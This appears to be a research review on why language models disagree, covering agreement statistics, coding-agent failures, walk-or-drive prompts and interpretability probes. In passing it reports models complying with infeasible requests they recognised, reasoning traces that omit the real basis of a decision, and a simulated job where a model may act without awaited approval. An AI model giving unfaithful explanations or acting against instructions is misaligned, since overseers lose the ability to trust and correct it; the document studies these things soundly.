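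| Edit | Function name | Models | Pass rate | Observed unanimity | Expected unanimity | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | shown | 3 | 85% | 81% | 62% | 0.50 |
| Deletion | masked | 3 | 65% | 67% | 32% | 0.52 |
| Jargon | shown | 3 | 56% | 61% | 26% | 0.47 |
| Jargon | masked | 6 | 46% | 63% | 3% | 0.62 |
| Word swap | shown | 3 | 46% | 62% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Word swap | masked | 6 | 34% | 67% | 8% | 0.64 |

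For deletion, the lower pass rate alone would have cut unanimity by 30 points, but unanimity fell by 14, and chance-corrected agreement hardly changed. For jargon and word swaps, chance-corrected agreement rose when the name was masked. The published data therefore do not show that masking made the models disagree more than pass rates and panel size predict.

The six-model panel includes related models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and related models may agree more often than unrelated ones. This could inflate the agreement figures of 0.62 and 0.64, but it can't reverse the result. The three ordinary models were unanimous on at least 63 and 67 percent of the masked prompts, so their chance-corrected agreement was at least about 0.50 for both edits, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 when the name was shown.

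Rounding and unequal pass rates have little effect on expected unanimity. If the three models had passed 55, 65 and 75 percent of the masked deletion prompts, rather than 65 percent each, expected unanimity would be 31 percent instead of 32. Ismailov and Asanova sometimes call their pass rates medians, which adds some uncertainty.

Shared difficulty is a more serious problem, because models agree more than the formula predicts whenever some prompts are hard for all of them and others are easy for all, even if they have nothing else in common. With the name masked, pass rates on the deletion prompts fell sharply in the last few steps. Suppose each model passed 80 percent of the prompts up to the seventh deletion and 25 percent of those after the last three, which averages 65 percent. Calculated separately for the two groups, expected unanimity is 50 percent, and chance-corrected agreement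 drops from 0.52 to 0.34. With the name shown, pass rates stayed fairly level, so the 0.50 in that row would change much less. Masking may therefore have made the models diverge on deletion prompts after all, but the published averages aren't detailed enough to tell. Anyone with the individual verdicts could check by calculating the expected rate separately for each step, or by shuffling each model's verdicts only among problems at the same step. Shared difficulty matters less for word swaps, because pass rates fell in parallel with and without the name.

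The headline figure of 30 to 40 percent counts every prompt that split the panel, so it also overstates the difference a customer would notice after replacing one model with another. On masked deletion prompts, the average pair of models disagreed 22 percent of the time, up from 13 percent with the name shown. When a panel of six splits five to one, 5 of its 15 pairs disagree, and when it splits three to three, 9 do. The average pair therefore disagreed on somewhere between 12 and 22 percent of masked jargon prompts and between 11 and 20 percent of masked word swaps.

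### Confidence intervals from whole problems

All these figures come from 50 problems, and the published error bars treat related edits as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why this is wrong for any benchmark with related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. A group of related questions counts as one observation if they always get the same result, and as one observation per question if their results are unrelated. Most data fall in between.

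If an average of *m* prompts come from each problem and their results have a correlation of ρ, then by a standard estimate the variance is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1), called the design effect. Each version of the deletion experiment had 549 prompts, or about 11 per problem. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 6, and the 549 prompts are worth about 91 independent ones. The 14-point fall in unanimity then has a margin of error of about 13 points, if the two versions are treated as separate samples. The small change in chance-corrected agreement, from 0.50 to 0.52, has a margin of roughly 0.2 either way, which is wide enough to hide a real divergence or convergence. The increases for jargon and word swaps could also be noise.

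Researchers with the individual verdicts don't have to guess the correlation. They can use a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole problems:

1. Put everything that comes from one problem into a bundle: all its edits, with the name shown and masked, and the results of every model and every run.
2. Draw 50 bundles at random with replacement, so that some problems appear more than once and others not at all.
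3. Recalculate the pass rates, the expected unanimity and the chance-corrected agreement for each version, and subtract one version from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the confidence interval.

Subtracting within each draw matters because both versions contain the same problems. If a hard problem lowers agreement in both, much of its effect cancels out.

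Some studies already resample this way. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals from 200 groups. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27 percent and left the ranking of the models unchanged. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had only 20 items, each with 84 outputs. One effect had a p-value of 0.025 in the ordinary analysis and 0.18 when items were resampled. The paper kept the 0.025 as its main result because rare outcomes make the bootstrap unstable with so few items. But 20 items are also too few for much confidence in the ordinary analysis.

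*GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard clustered methods, and the LeetCode study only just meets it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that ordinary clustered intervals can fail in small samples and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. Estimating kappa precisely takes a lot of data even without clustering. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5 and 400 independent trials, the 95 percent interval was still about 0.2 wide, and it was wider when pass rates were close to 0 or 100 percent.

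Resampling can also be done at two levels with a hierarchical bootstrap, which first draws problems and then draws prompts within each one. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated data with several texts per person. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than drawing all of a person's texts together when each person wrote a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each wrote only a few. The method suits repeated runs of one prompt better than a series of cumulative edits. The tenth deletion always follows the ninth, so the steps are not a random sample, and it makes more sense to keep each series whole.

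What to resample depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had people run small GPT-4.1 models on competition mathematics using their own prompt wording, then measured the correlation between the consistency of a model's answers and whether its most common answer was right. One correlation was 0.59, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.65 when Ding resampled the problems, but 0.37 to 0.75 when he resampled the 18 people and then the problems within each person's set. The narrower interval leaves out uncertainty about how other people would word the prompt.

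The same applies to models. Six models make 15 pairs, but each model belongs to five of them, so one unusual model affects a third of the data. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled their 38 models rather than the 703 pairs. *GYROval* reports that even with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. Resampling the LeetCode problems can show how precisely that study measured disagreement among its six models, but with so few models, from only three companies, the study can't support a claim about frontier models in general.

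## Working out what each model assumed

When two models disagree, they may have assumed different things, but the disagreement alone doesn't show what they assumed, or whether they assumed anything. To find out, a researcher can group the answers by what they do, trace each group to a phrase or gap in the prompt, and then change only that phrase or fill only that gap to see whether the answers change.

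For example, suppose six models write programs for LeetCode's word-counting problem from the description alone, and a researcher runs the programs on "a", tab, "b". Four return 2 and two return 1, because the description doesn't specify whether tabs separate words. The researcher then adds the sentence "Tabs count as spaces" and asks for new programs. If the two models whose programs returned 1 now write programs that return 2, the missing sentence probably caused the disagreement. The other four models also need a test with the opposite sentence, because a model that always splits at any whitespace would pass the first test without using the new sentence.

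Yang and colleagues could check for unstated requirements directly because they had a list of them. Usually no such list exists, and evaluators have to work out what to look for by reading the outputs.

### Group the answers by what they do

Programs that look different can behave identically, so comparing outputs makes more sense than comparing code. The researcher runs every program on the same inputs and groups those with the same outputs. This doesn't require an answer key, although a key helps later.

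This kind of comparison is modeled on a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same program, to find out whether the programs would fail on different inputs. They often failed on the same ones. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of programmers. They used the original specification, for a program that takes radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They had 23 models, each in its own company's scaffold or another one, attempt the program once in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those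 of a reference program.

No failures turned up in 27 of the programs. The other 21 failed between a few dozen times or fewer and 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. To find how many such inputs to expect by chance, let P₀ be the probability that no program fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, given each program's own failure rate and assuming independence. The expected number is

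1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁) ≈ 115.

The failures were more alike than this comparison suggests, because one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the expected 115. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, the expected number was 2.7 and the observed number was 419.

The figure of 429 is the number of inputs, and there were far fewer mistakes than that. Ron and colleagues also counted pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, and their counts add up to 121. With 21 faulty programs, the only way to get 121 matching pairs is a group of 16 programs (120 pairs) and a group of two. The 16 programs, eight in Rust and four each in Python and Pascal, all failed on the same 419 inputs, regardless of company, model or programming language.

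If a researcher had compared only those 16 programs, the programs would have agreed on which of the million inputs were unproblematic, and nothing would have looked wrong. Comparison with the reference program and the 27 programs without failures exposed the errors. A small panel is less likely to reveal them. About a quarter of all possible panels of three contain at least two of the 16, so a majority vote in those panels would be wrong on the 419 inputs. In about 3 percent of all panels, all three members are from the 16, so there would be no disagreement to investigate.

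The choice of inputs matters too. A program in the group fails on about one random input in 2,400, so it has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. Two groups look like one until they are tested on an input where they differ. Inputs designed to probe a suspected gap, like the tab, reveal such differences much more efficiently than random ones.

Grouping models by behaviour also doesn't reliably group them by assumption. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, about how values on a grid connect, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same fault, which was that they relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were. Grouping by behaviour would have split this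 fault across many groups. It can also put programs with different assumptions in the same group. On another problem, many programs used a slow method and timed out on the same large inputs. A shared timeout like this is poor evidence of a shared assumption, because a model can write slow code under any reading of a task.

### Trace each group to a phrase or a gap

Ron and colleagues traced the failures by recording which of the 15 conditions each program got wrong and then reading the code. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

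The two circles can be very different. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) encloses them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they don't. Working out this example by hand would catch the mistake without a second program for comparison.

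Conditions 3 and 10 concern the angle that three points form, and the specification leaves open whether to measure the interior angle or the one that completes the full turn. The choice would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but it matters here because programs must compare numbers with a supplied function that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a small fraction of their size. For example, if that fraction were 1 percent, an interior angle of 2.00 radians would count as smaller than a limit of 2.03, because the gap is 1.5 percent. Measured the other way, the angle would be 4.28 and the limit 4.25. The gap would still be 0.03, but that is only 0.7 percent of the larger numbers, so the two would count as equal and the condition would fail. The reference program used the interior angle, while the faulty programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other one.

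Both were failures according to the answer key, but only the angle problem exposed an ambiguity. Either reading of the angle is defensible, and a better specification would make clear which one is meant. This ambiguity affected few programs. Most of the coincident failures came from programs that used the circumcircle. The wording about the circle is unambiguous, and these programs shared a false rule of geometry rather than a different reading of the task. This result is a reason to be cautious about the claim that disagreement reveals assumptions.

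Disagreement can still be a good way to find gaps in a specification. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) had three models follow a long written specification to convert databases from Oracle's format to PostgreSQL. In a pilot, differences between the outputs helped reveal 12 gaps in the specification. Three of the gaps led to code that PostgreSQL rejected, such as a link between two columns with incompatible number types. Reviewers had missed all three. Each affected only one model's output and disappeared after a change to one rule.

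Agreement was much harder to interpret. On 75 larger conversion tasks, the full specification raised the share of outputs that loaded without errors from 60 to 88 percent. But the models agreed with one another on 83.8 percent of decisions with the specification and 83.1 percent without it, because they were mostly following the same industry conventions in both cases. An earlier run had found 97 percent agreement on error codes. Grynets and colleagues later noticed that the models had never received the rules on error codes, so those rules could not explain the agreement. In another test, the models agreed more after a revision because both had started ignoring the same rule.

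Anyone who traces an answer to a phrase should delete the phrase and run the models again. If the answer stays the same, the phrase wasn't responsible. This test also needs repeated runs, because when Grynets and colleagues reran identical prompts, the measured effect of the specification on a typical type of decision varied by 14.4 percentage points.

### Change one fact: walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to get their car washed 50 metres away should walk or drive. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the original poster tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five got it right every time.

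Those five models may have taken the car into account when the others didn't, or they may just tend to answer "drive". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate the two explanations by changing the errand. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, so walking makes sense. A model that used the fact about the car should now switch to "walk", while one that just tends to answer "drive" will still do so.

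Selectivity measures this switch:

S = P("drive" when the errand requires the car) − P("drive" when it doesn't).

A model that always switches correctly has a selectivity of 1. A model that always answers "drive", always answers "walk" or answers at random has a selectivity of 0. If a model answers "drive" 90 percent of the time when the errand requires the car and 30 percent when it doesn't, its selectivity is 0.6.

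### The one model that answered "drive"

Li and colleagues first tested seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They added the word "Final:" after each question and read off the probability of the next word being "walk" or "drive", without letting the model write anything. The score is

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They repeated the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

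If the need for the car alone determined the answer, the car-wash score should be negative and constant across distances. If it were only one influence among others, the score should fall with distance, as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for the car wash, 10 m away | Average difference over all distances | Shortest distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
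|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

At 100 metres, six of the models favoured walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question, and GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six. Its verdicts therefore disagree completely with those of the other six models, but this doesn't establish that only GPT-OSS-120B took into account that the car must go too.

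The sweeps don't show that GPT-OSS-120B followed a different kind of rule, even though it gave a different answer. Its score for the car wash fell with distance, like the others'. The errand lowered its score by 2.5 on average, about the same as for Qwen3.5-27B and a quarter of the effect on Qwen3-4B, both of which answered "walk". But GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured walking in the first place, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its preference was so weak that any of the other models' shifts would have been enough to change its answer to "drive".

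Li and colleagues rely heavily on the correlation between each model's two curves, which was at least 0.80 for all seven models in this scenario and in two similar ones, about a petrol station and a tyre shop. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. A falling curve isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a model could treat the need for the car as decisive and still favour driving more strongly at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres. The size of the shift is better evidence, and so is GPT-OSS-120B's record on related questions, which its one correct answer about a car wash did little to predict. It favoured walking to the tyre shop in two of six wordings. In a wider set of 500 prompts, where models wrote out their answers, it got only 31.7 percent right when something had to be at the destination, compared with an average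 of 61.5 percent for 14 models.

The sweeps are also limited because the coffee question differs from the car-wash question in more than whether the user needs the car. Models may simply associate coffee shops with walking. To isolate one fact, the two versions should differ in as little else as possible.

### One hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues built such a set, called CORE-100. It contains 100 everyday choices, each in two versions that differ by a small edit, typically a word or two. Only one version has a hidden requirement that favours the more demanding option. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which changes the sensible way to move the object. The choices go well beyond driving, and some involve a shop that doesn't offer the service or a step that must happen first.

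Five human raters judged each version to decide the right answer, and at least four had to prefer the same option. They did not see the other version of the same scenario in that round. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed. The final set included 100 of the 141 candidates. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

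The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the more demanding option, which is "drive" in the car-wash case. The last two columns rank the models by accuracy when the requirement applies, which is the usual measure, and by selectivity.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement absent | Selectivity | Rank by accuracy when it applies | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
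| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
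| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | | |

Every model was more likely to apply a requirement that wasn't there than to miss one that was. Accuracy on the usual questions doesn't show this, because a model that always picks the cautious option gets them all right. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all the usual questions correctly but fell to fourth place when the other question in each pair was also counted. GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth.

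The order near the top isn't firm. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.74 to 0.89 and the one for DeepSeek R1 from 0.78 to 0.90, so the two could easily swap places. The gap between the top five and Llama 4 Scout is firmer. As Li and colleagues point out, the human figure is somewhat inflated, because the pairs were selected using the same ratings, which excluded pairs that confused people.

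Comparing each model's answers to both versions of a question can show why two models disagree on one version. Going by their most common answers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B each picked the demanding option in both versions of 19 pairs. GPT-OSS-120B also picked the easy option in both versions of 14 pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. So when the two disagree about a question where the requirement applies, the usual reason is that GPT-OSS-120B missed the requirement.

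Most of the requirements the models missed were of the car-wash type, where something has to be at the destination. On these questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes, while GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47 percent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28 percent. GPT-5.4 was right every time on most other kinds of requirement. An average over all the questions would not show where these models differ most.

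A researcher can also add the suspected missing fact. Li and colleagues wrote a third version of each question that stated the requirement (for example, that the couch is far too heavy to carry) and a fourth that added an irrelevant clause of similar length (the colour of the couch's cover). The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout and by 12 points more for GPT-OSS-120B. Both models had often missed the requirement but could use it when the prompt stated it.

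If an added fact doesn't change the answer, the model may have had the fact and not used it. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, but the model answered "drive" in only 6 of 20 runs. When the instructions made it describe the situation and the task before recommending anything, it answered "drive" in 17 of 20 runs, without being told where the car was. All 17 of those replies described the task as getting *the car* to the car wash, while the three failures described it as a trip for the person. How the prompt supplies the fact also matters, because a model has to infer the requirement from the car's location, whereas the clause about the heavy couch nearly states it.

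Each version also needs its own answer key. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the CORE-100 answers using notes that described the hidden requirement. When the requirement was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong because it still applied the requirement from the notes. When given only the question and the right answer, the same grader made no errors in 480 cases.

### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

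A model's explanation may not match its answer, so asking each model what it assumed can mislead, though it would be far less work. The same applies to the chain of thought in which reasoning models write out their steps. In the LeetCode study, explanations often changed noticeably while the programs still solved the old problem.

The car wash question provides unusually clear examples. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside the long instructions of an interview-coaching product. In one version, 6 of 20 replies recommended driving, which is the right answer, and 7 mentioned that the car had to be there, but only 2 did both. So four replies gave the right answer without the reason, and five gave the reason without clearly recommending driving. In a separate trial, a reply opened with "Short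 answer: Walk", then explained that the car has to be there to be washed, and ended by recommending driving. The product's instructions encouraged the model to put its conclusion first, so the reasoning that followed can't have produced the opening answer.

Similar explanations can also accompany opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared a model's chains of thought when it gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The reasoning was 96 percent as similar as when a model gave the same answer both times. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed along with its answer. For the other models, a reader with only the reasoning would have had trouble telling which answer came next. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains of thought that contain no false reason but leave out an important part of the decision, so nobody could predict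 the model's action from them.

Models also can't reliably identify what would change their answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) had models rewrite an input so that their own answer to it would flip, and found the rewrites unreliable. Such a rewrite should be tested in a new conversation, because a model that can still see its first answer may be influenced by it.

Asking about an assumption can change the answers. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine, before answering, that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. The model then applied absent requirements 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A researcher who added this request to every prompt to reveal assumptions would have been studying the effect of the request.

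Explanations are still worth reading, because they suggest what to test. If the reason given for the advice is the short distance, the researcher can lengthen the distance in a fresh conversation and see whether the advice changes. The explanation only helps the researcher choose the edit, and the evidence comes from comparing the two answers.

### Noticing an obstacle and going ahead anyway

A model may correctly point out a problem and still not act on it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-powered car at a petrol station. The requests include numbers that can prompt a model to calculate. The right reply points out the obstacle and doesn't provide a plan that ignores it.

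The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this 54.8 percent of the time. Depending on the model, 13.2 to 44.0 percent of replies recognised the obstacle but went along with the request anyway. These rates don't estimate everyday performance, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests to make a model fail.

The comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves. GLM-5.1 recognised the obstacle and refused in 27.1 percent of replies, and recognised it but complied in 44.0 percent, a total of 71.1 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 44.5 and 13.2 percent, a total of 57.7 percent. GLM-5.1 noticed more obstacles, at least before getting deep into the calculation, but passed far fewer items. In many cases, the two models differed in what they did about a problem that both had noticed. Someone who looked only at passes and failures might instead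 conclude that GLM-5.1 more often assumed the plan would work.

Wu and colleagues also write that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 percent of the time even after recognising the obstacle. This figure leaves out every reply in which the model recognised the obstacle and refused. Including those replies lowers the rate to about 56 percent.

They call this behaviour "sycophantic compliance", which presumes that the model was trying to please the user. The model may instead have treated the request as an arithmetic exercise, with a plan that nobody would carry out. That would be the kind of hidden task assumption this procedure is meant to find. It could be tested by adding to the prompt that the user is about to carry out the plan, then checking whether the model refuses. Wu and colleagues instead took replies in which four models had noticed the obstacle but complied, and asked the same models about the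 underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90 percent of the new answers were right. They conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models possessed, but correct answers are unsurprising here because the original replies had already mentioned the obstacle.

Telling models to check first whether a request is feasible also raised the pass rate. But every request in SaliTrap contains an obstacle, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. To show whether the instruction made models better at spotting obstacles or just more likely to object, a test would need to pair each request with a feasible version, for example one that replaces the slotted spoon with a ladle.

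## Whether different answers come from different internal rules

Matched prompts can show that a fact changes one model's answer and not another's, but not what inside the models is responsible. There are at least three ways for two models to end up with different answers to the same altered prompt:

- They may use different heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that link a cue to an answer and often work, but not whenever the cue is present. One model might pick an algorithm from the function name and the other from the first sentence of the description.
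- They may use the same heuristic with different strengths or thresholds. Both might rely on the function name, but one stops doing so when a few words of the description contradict it, while the other needs a dozen.
- Their developers may have trained them to follow different policies about what to say. Both might register that a description makes no sense, but one asks what the user meant and the other writes a program anyway.

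### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of a prompt in which the description increasingly contradicts the function name. Model A stops following the name at version 4, and model B at version 7. If they share a heuristic and differ only in their thresholds, they will disagree only on versions 4 to 6, where B follows the name and A doesn't. The direction should be the same on other problems, so there should be hardly any prompts on which A follows the name and B doesn't.

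If two models use different heuristics, they should disagree in both directions, and removing the name should change only one model's answers. If they differ in policy, their disagreement should depend more on the form of the request than on its subject, and it should shrink when the prompt dictates the form of the reply, for example by telling the models not to ask questions.

Real results are messier, because verdicts vary by chance and more than one of the explanations can apply at once. A single answer can also be misleading. On the car-wash question, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving while six other models favoured walking, but its score fell with distance in much the same way as theirs.

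Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, show how to look for thresholds using only a model's outputs, and how hard that is. They put nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a leak and can enter an intervention code, although its instructions tell it to wait for approval. The stakes rise over five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Each level has five wordings, and each model answered every combination of level and wording 100 times. A model with a threshold should change its answer at most once as the stakes rise.

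In the most extreme case across the three jobs, changing only the wording shifted the rate of a decision by 99 percentage points at a single level. A threshold measured with one wording may therefore not apply to another, so comparing two models' thresholds requires testing several wordings as well as several levels.

### GPT-5 keeps its reasoning to itself

The clearest recent difference between frontier models is in what they say about their answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) gave 300 pairs of prompts, each a request with and without an added instruction, to six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B. The requests had no right answers, so the same six models also sorted all the replies into categories, without being told which model wrote each one. Each reply's final label was the one chosen by most of the five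 models that hadn't written it.

In 100 of the pairs, the added instruction asked for reasoning. For example, someone wants help deciding whether to call an ex, and the second version adds "Walk through your reasoning step by step before giving me your answer." GPT-5 declined to share its reasoning but still answered on 99 of these 100 prompts. None of the other five models did this on any of the 100.

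Each model answered each prompt only once, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The category needs more caution, because Jalal-Kamali derived it from GPT-5's replies to the first 20 prompts. Its definition lists phrases to look for, such as "I can't share my internal reasoning", so a model that left out its reasoning without saying so would not have counted. Defining the category this way helps explain why GPT-5 scored so close to 100 percent, but not why no other model ever used such a phrase. The result also held on the 80 prompts that were not used to write the categories.

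A trained policy is the most likely cause of GPT-5's refusals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists hidden chains of thought among the information that may be privileged, and under it, models should refuse when a user probes for such information. GPT-5 refused to walk through its reasoning across 100 different questions but still gave substantive answers, as we would expect if it were following a rule about disclosure. Jalal-Kamali doesn't make this connection, which remains an inference. This version of the Spec dates from October 2025, about two months after GPT-5, and doesn't show what GPT-5's training contained. If the rule is the cause, GPT-5 applies it very broadly, because a user who asks a model to walk through its reasoning isn't necessarily asking for its *hidden* reasoning. The other five models explained their advice. An easy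 test would be to ask GPT-5 for "the main reasons for your advice" instead and see whether it gives them.

Another 100 pairs tested an instruction to leave ethics out of practical advice. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted on 25 prompts and GPT-5 on 21, while the other four models together resisted once in 400 responses. When they resisted, Claude more often objected and then gave the advice, while GPT-5 more often refused to give it. DeepSeek-R1 never resisted, although its visible reasoning brought up the ethical concern on 83 of the 100 prompts before setting it aside. A mention counted even if the reasoning only repeated the instruction to ignore ethics, so the 83 mentions are weak evidence of what DeepSeek-R1 would have identified unprompted. They don't establish that it identified the same concerns as Claude and differed only in its policy on stating them.

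### A direction inside Llama

Examining a model's internal workings directly requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most of the six models are closed, so Jalal-Kamali examined Llama, whose weights are public. Llama never withheld its reasoning, so Jalal-Kamali studied a different behaviour. On the remaining 100 requests, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away", Llama mostly either answered or asked for clarification. With no added instruction, it asked for clarification on 42 of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 60, and no other model did so on more than 5.

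As Llama reads a prompt, each of its 80 layers updates a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. Jalal-Kamali recorded these numbers at the last token of the prompt and fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses them to predict whether Llama will ask or answer. At the best layer, the probe was 87 percent accurate on prompts not used to fit it, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Some of that accuracy comes from the prompts themselves. A probe fitted to a much smaller Llama model, which wrote none of the replies, still reached 72 percent. This is presumably because some requests are vaguer than others, and any competent model represents that difference.

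A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, Jalal-Kamali took the average list for prompts on which Llama asked, subtracted the average for the rest and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction *v*. Adding α*v* at layer 40 while Llama wrote its replies changed how often it asked, on 50 prompts that had played no part in calculating *v*:

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
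|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that ask for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

One of the two strongest pushes raises the behaviour from 40 percent in the normal state to 86 percent, and the other lowers it to 0. Jalal-Kamali describes this as driving the behaviour from 0 to 86 percent, which compares the two pushes with each other rather than with the normal state. Both pushes are also large relative to the list at that layer, which typically has a length of about 12.

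The opposite experiment removes the direction by replacing the list *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* at every layer. Llama then asked on 9 of 50 prompts instead of 21. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the prompts used for calculating *v* with those used for testing, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. These results are good evidence that *v* contributes to Llama's choice between asking and answering.

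The experiment distinguishes between prompts within one model, so it doesn't explain why Llama asks less often than Claude and more often than GPT-5. Those differences could have any of the three causes. Claude might have a similar direction with a lower threshold, respond to other features of the request, or follow a trained policy of checking before it writes. The experiment also provides no evidence about GPT-5's withheld reasoning.

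A mechanism found in one model may not apply to another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that small models from different families produce the same capability through different mechanisms. Even one model can use several mechanisms for what looks like one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit, the set of internal components responsible for a behaviour, identified on one variant of a task often failed to account for the model's behaviour on another.

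There is also evidence that models can share mechanisms. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar algorithms across training stages and model sizes, and found that further training often strengthened existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. Because that work mostly compares related models, it makes a shared mechanism more plausible for two versions of Llama than for Llama and Claude.

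### Disagreement where the written rules run out

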